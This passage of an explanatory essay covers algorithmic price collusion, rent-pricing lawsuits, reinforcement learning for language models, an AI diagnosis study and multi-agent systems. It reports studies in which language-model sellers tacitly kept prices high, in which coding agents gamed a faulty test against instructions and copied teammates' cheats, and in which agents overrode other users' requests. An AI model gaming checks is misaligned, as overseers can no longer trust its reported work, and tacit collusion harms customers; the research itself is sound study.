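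| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4, told that undercutting sells more** | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| **GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profit** | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| **Monopoly** | 1.92 | 33.75 |

A 2025 follow-up by Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

GPT-4's plans often cited the risk of a price war as a reason not to cut prices. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested them. They returned to early points in the runs, replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model choose prices again. Its prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also erased the model's other notes in both tests, so that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

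The evidence that the models retaliated is weaker. With the instructions that led to the highest prices, a model cut its price by about 1 cent in the period after its competitor cut by 10 cents. This doesn't prove that the model was punishing its competitor, because a seller in this market that cared only about its immediate profit would also respond to a cut. Near the competitive price, it would cut by roughly 4 cents for every 10.

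The models also did not behave like the patient sellers in the theory. When Fish and colleagues told them to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make undercutting more attractive, the average price hardly changed (1.685, against 1.689 without the instruction), and the models mentioned price wars more often in their plans. They may be repeating business advice from their training data instead of working out an equilibrium, but customers would pay the higher price in either case.

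### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. Clark and Ershov explain that a company that independently adopts pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the software learns to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues attribute this leniency partly to regulators' view that it is extremely difficult for people to collude without an agreement.

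The most prominent court cases, over rent-pricing software from the Texas company RealPage, involve something closer to a traditional cartel. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed lawsuits accusing RealPage and some 50 large landlords of using the software to collude on higher rents. The theory is known as *hub-and-spoke* collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier instead of talking to each other.

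A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). They cover people who rented homes priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, according to the settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The court did not decide who was right, so the legal question remains open.

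Governments have brought their own cases. In November 2025 the US Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents and bar it from training on private data less than a year old. LivCor, owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Two other landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

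New York and California passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York's law prohibits landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that pools and analyses data from several owners. RealPage sued to block it, arguing that it restricts speech. California's law covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing a business into adopting the algorithm's prices.

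Both laws address coordination through shared software. They would probably not cover two sellers whose separate programs had each learned to keep prices high, as in the simulations. Looking for intent would not help either, since the sellers might have none. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion and got the answer that it would not. They cite Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

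### What would a regulator measure?

Jordan's proposal to regulate equilibria instead of algorithms fits this problem well in one respect, because high prices are a property of the market, not of any one program. The trained Q-learning programs lost most of their extra profit when they met new partners. In Germany, a regulator that examined a single station's software might have found nothing wrong, because the effect on margins depended on whether the station's competitors had also adopted such software. In the coin-toss example, A's algorithm is a standard learning method and B's rule ignores A.

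A regulator could start by estimating the profit gain $\Delta$. This is easy in a simulation, where the researchers chose the costs and the demand, but harder in a real market, where the regulator may get the costs wrong. If it thinks a unit costs 1, the competitive price would be 1.47, and a price of 1.79 might look like collusion. But if the true cost is 1.30, the competitive price in the same model is about 1.74, only slightly below what the sellers charge. The German study avoided estimating the competitive price by comparing markets where all, some or none of the stations had adopted the software. A regulator could do the same if it knew which sellers used which software.

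Even with a good measurement, the regulator wouldn't know whom to punish. A fuel station can control its own software but not its competitors', and fining it for high margins would amount to price control. A firm can more easily obey a rule about what its algorithm may do, such as the proposed RealPage settlement's ban on using competitors' private data.

Calvano and colleagues suggest another test, which their own experiment demonstrates. Courts and regulators could obtain the programs, run them in a simulation of the market, and force one to undercut the others to see whether they retaliate. This examines algorithms, but it measures how they respond to each other, so it doesn't belong clearly on either side of Jordan's distinction. The regulator would have to test the programs that actually compete with each other, because a program may behave quite differently towards a stand-in. The test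 would also miss high prices that arise without threats of retaliation.

Regulators can also change the conditions that make high prices stable. Suppose the two shops are very patient, and each retaliates for six days once it notices a price cut. If a shop's competitor notices the cut the next day, the shop gains 5 and then loses 5 a day for six days, or 30 in total. If the competitor takes ten days to notice, the shop gains 50 and loses the same 30, so undercutting is profitable unless the retaliation lasts longer. Immediate disclosure of petrol prices helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also helps stations retaliate quickly. Delaying disclosure to competitors might therefore lower prices, but drivers would need another source for the information, and competitors could probably use that source too.

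Online marketplaces can intervene more directly, because they decide which products customers see. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest simulated a marketplace that showed a seller's product to more customers if the seller cut its price. This rule could benefit customers even when sellers used Q-learning programs that would otherwise have kept prices high. But simple versions of the rule were not always enough when the programs were set to give future profits a lot of weight.

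## Language models: from predicting text to acting among other agents

The language models that kept prices high in simulated markets were first trained to predict text. Developers then trained them to complete tasks, and now also run them in teams of up to 10,000. All three stages use versions of the same technology, so comparing them shows what changed at each step and whether the change required anything beyond optimisation.

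### From the next word to the whole task

A language model takes the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; with a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. Developers lower the average loss over trillions of words, most of which people wrote before the model existed. This stage, called *pre-training*, follows the standard recipe of fixed data, one loss and gradient descent.

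In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own data. Developers give it a task with a result they can check, such as a mathematics problem or a program with a bug, and score each complete attempt $y$ with a reward $r(y)$. If $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes attempt $y$, the aim is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(y)\,].$$

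The parameters now determine which attempts turn up, much as a bank's model determines which borrowers it observes. But a bank doesn't know how a new model would change its borrowers' behaviour. Developers know exactly how new parameters would change the attempts, because they can compute the probability of every word the model writes. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the slope of the objective is

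$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,].$$

The right side is an average over the model's own attempts, so developers can estimate it by letting the model try.

A widely used version from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts at a problem succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

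Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power for each thing the model learns, because the model receives only one number as a reward for an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of words, whereas pre-training corrects it at every word. DeepSeek spent about 147,000 processor-hours turning its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. That was around 5% of the 2.8 million hours it had spent on V3. By December 2025, it was spending more than 10% as much on the later stages of training V3.2 as on pre-training. The American company xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. The share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning has probably risen since, but comparable figures for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find.

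Training of this kind teaches a model to make decisions. A model that repairs software chooses which file to open, whether to run a test and when to stop, and each choice affects what it sees next. But the tests it has to pass don't change in response to its strategy, so training is still mathematically a search for the highest point of a single function.

### A diagnosis built from questions and tests

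Medical diagnosis also involves choosing what to find out, and mistakes are more serious. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references, and 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

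Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The system or physician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, which has the full case file, reveals only what the questions and tests would uncover. If a test isn't in the file, this model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the real doctors never thought the test worth ordering.

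MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

A useful test changes the probabilities of the possible diagnoses. Suppose two diseases are equally likely. A $1,000 scan comes back abnormal for 90% of patients with either disease, so either result leaves the probability of each disease at 50%. A question about diet costs almost nothing, and 80% of patients with the first disease would answer yes, compared with 20% of those with the second. A yes therefore raises the probability of the first disease to 80%.

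In one of the journal's cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model alone suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser first and got the diagnosis right for $795. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes another case from the *Science* paper, in which a patient kept falling and had bleeding gums. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disorders, but MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

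These results bear on the claim in Jordan's 2025 paper that language models would remain untrustworthy for high-stakes decisions until researchers made the management of uncertainty "a first-class citizen" of their work. He argued that part of what looks like reasoning about uncertainty in these models is an illusion, because they reproduce the words of people who were reasoning about it.

The study counts against the idea of a mere illusion. A system that only imitated doctors' language would have trouble choosing informative tests in cases it had not seen. Nori and colleagues got similar results on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. On the other hand, MAI-DxO keeps explicit probabilities and looks for evidence against its current diagnosis, which is the kind of design Jordan asked for. In the 2025 version, it raised accuracy by an average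 of 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

The benefit was smaller for stronger models. With o3, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the average cost of tests fell by 40%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the final study, also attributes much of the improvement in diagnosis to better underlying models. Ordinary training seems to have supplied much of the skill that Jordan thought would need separate research, though it was less effective at teaching models to avoid unnecessary tests.

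A "trustworthy" system must be more than accurate, however. All the patients in the hard cases were seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease in someone healthy. A physician also needs to know whether the system's probabilities are calibrated, which the 83% score doesn't measure. A diagnosis is only a prediction, like the heart patient's 0.71, and the study measured neither treatment nor recovery. It also compared the system with individual generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

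### When preferences go round in a circle

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. If someone asks for advice on a difficult letter, the best evidence of quality is what people prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to give each answer a score $s$. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

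$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. The formula gives a probability of 2/3 only when the scores differ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A's score must therefore be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's. These differences add up to 2.08, but they should add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair.

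This can happen even when every rater is consistent. If a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785.

A language model trained on three equal scores has no reason to avoid giving A every time, even though people would prefer C two times in three. Rémi Munos, Michal Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed treating the choice as a game in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Two policies each give an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

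$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In the example, the equilibrium strategy is to give each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent that always gives C, A wins one time in three, B wins two times in three, and C wins half the time, so the strategy wins half the time on average. The same is true against an opponent that always gives A or always gives B, so no opponent can win more than half the time.

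The equilibrium and the score can also favour different answers when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40, so the equilibrium always gives A. But if raters compare all pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons on average, because everyone prefers it to C, and the reward model gives it the highest score. Without C, A would score highest. Adding a poor answer doesn't change the equilibrium, which is an advantage. Still, 40% of raters put A last and nobody puts B last, so a developer could reasonably prefer B.

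To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues train the model against a mixture of its current version and its starting version. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The method therefore doesn't require averaging many large networks, which was the difficulty poker programs faced. They tested it on summaries of online posts.

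The published recipes for leading open models don't use Nash learning. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 learned from automatic checks and reward scores. Meta trained Llama 3 partly with *direct preference optimisation*, which skips the separate reward model but assumes the same formula for preferences. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, comes closer to self-play. One model writes proofs, another looks for errors, and improvement in either gives the other harder material. But the checker's reward depends on marking accurately, not on defeating the writer, so the two don't play a zero-sum game. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full recipes for their strongest models, and any of them could be using Nash learning. The growth of training on checkable tasks makes Nash learning less necessary, because people's tastes don't affect whether a proof is correct.

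### Teams that share a goal

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), which is about a century of work for a single agent if they all ran throughout. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

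Anthropic used teams of agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents wrote the first complete version, published in September, and that 1,000 agents running a newer model later reproduced it with general tools and a shared database. The newer model took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

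The agents in such a team all want the same result, so the best plan for the team is also an equilibrium, because no agent could improve the result by departing from the plan alone. But a team can get stuck at a worse equilibrium. Suppose two agents are each writing half of a proof, and the halves fit together only if both use the same definitions. The proof is worth 10 if both use one set of definitions, 6 if both use another, and nothing if they use different sets. If both are using the worse set, neither can improve the proof by switching alone. A shared database can solve this by letting them agree to switch together. A program that checks proofs can also reject any faulty contribution.

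Checks are less helpful when they contain mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

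Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could look at a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The table shows the results of an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| OpenAI model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-5.6-luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
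| **gpt-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **gpt-5.6-terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents that saw no example of cheating still cheated, partly because they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents told this, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, though it was nearly always labelled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

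Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause, because neighbours in a network can be alike for other reasons.

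The results resemble a game with two equilibria, in which either everybody follows the rule or nearly everybody breaks it. But the agents had no payoffs to maximise, so their cheating doesn't clearly count as a best response. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and supplies a method that works. The behaviour also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

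An engineer who tested each of these agents alone would have concluded that they rarely cheat. This supports Jordan's view that researchers need to study the group as well as its members, even when the members' interests don't conflict.

### Agents that work for different people

Economists call the person for whom an agent acts its *principal*. When several principals each send an agent, the agents' goals may conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can use each other like tools, making a clear request and getting a clear response. They have more trouble working with peers that have their own goals when there is no clear hierarchy.

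*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users who shared something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse with separate agents. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

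The agents' failures resemble those in the game with two hospitals, but they seem to have come from mistakes, such as ordering food before reading messages, rather than from best responses. The hospitals had conflicting incentives, which better communication alone would not remove. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents shared a budget better when they had a designated leader and clear priorities, and that making them read their messages before ordering rescued more failed food orders than trying again.

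Mistakes by some agents can still change which strategies work best for others. Gagan Bansal, Wenyue Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which customers' agents search for businesses such as restaurants, message the businesses' agents and pay for an offer. It resembles the restaurant market that Wadia and colleagues imagined. With ideal search results, the best models came near the highest possible benefit for customers, but they did much worse in more realistic conditions. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

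Suppose two restaurants each sell a meal that costs them $10 to make. Each can reply immediately with its standard price of $20, or take a minute to work out an offer of $15. Suppose also that customers' agents choose the faster offer ten times out of eleven, and choose at random when both offers arrive together. The expected profits per customer are then as follows, with restaurant A's first.

| | B replies at once | B takes a minute |
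|---|---|---|
| **A replies at once** | $5.00, $5.00 | $9.09, $0.45 |
| **A takes a minute** | $0.45, $9.09 | $2.50, $2.50 |

Each restaurant does better by replying at once, whatever the other does, so both do and customers pay $20. If customers' agents waited and compared prices, a restaurant that charged $20 against a rival's $15 would get no customers, so both would charge $15. Bansal and colleagues measured the bias but not how businesses would adapt to it. Their experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

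Researchers have begun to train models for such situations. In *ToMPO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that common methods such as GRPO judge each action from a single agent's point of view and neglect other agents' strategies. They trained a small model on games in which agents repeatedly choose partners and then decide how much effort to contribute. Their method did 35% better than GRPO on a combined measure of following the rules and achieving a good result for the group. During training, however, the other players' choices came from records of games played by OpenAI's o3, so they could not change in response to what the small model was learning. The training problem was therefore still to maximise a reward in a fixed environment.

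### Is maximising reward enough?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, see no need for a separate science of equilibria to build capable agents. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human text is running out as a source of progress and that agents will learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their evidence includes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Rewards would come from real-world measurements, such as changes in someone's heart rate or exam results, and user feedback would adjust which ones count.

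In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton treated other agents as part of an agent's environment. They argued that an agent maximising its long-run reward would learn to anticipate and influence the others when doing so increased that reward. It might even do better than an equilibrium strategy by exploiting opponents' mistakes.

Jordan would agree that intelligence operates among other agents. In his interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he described not knowing whether somebody wants to exploit him or collaborate with him. The disagreement is partly about whose problem is being solved. A company training an agent can treat everyone else as part of the environment and maximise the agent's objective, but a marketplace or regulator has to choose rules for all the agents at once, and each agent's environment consists of the others.

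The evidence on training favours Silver and Sutton. Developers have trained models on a large scale to make decisions as well as predictions, but their published methods mostly maximise a score. No published recipe for a leading model has adopted the alternative, Nash learning. The major mathematical results of 2026 came from agents that shared a goal and had a reliable way to check results. When agents serve different people, equilibria matter for how the whole system behaves, but research on such systems still consists mainly of simulations.

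One way to tell which view applies to a failure is to ask whether better agents would fix it. A customer's agent that waited for a second offer would remove the restaurants' reason to rush, and an agent that read its messages would spoil fewer group orders. More training could teach agents to do both. But better agents would not make the hospitals share their records, and sellers' agents that looked further ahead might find it easier to keep prices high. Fixing those failures requires changing the rules or the payments.
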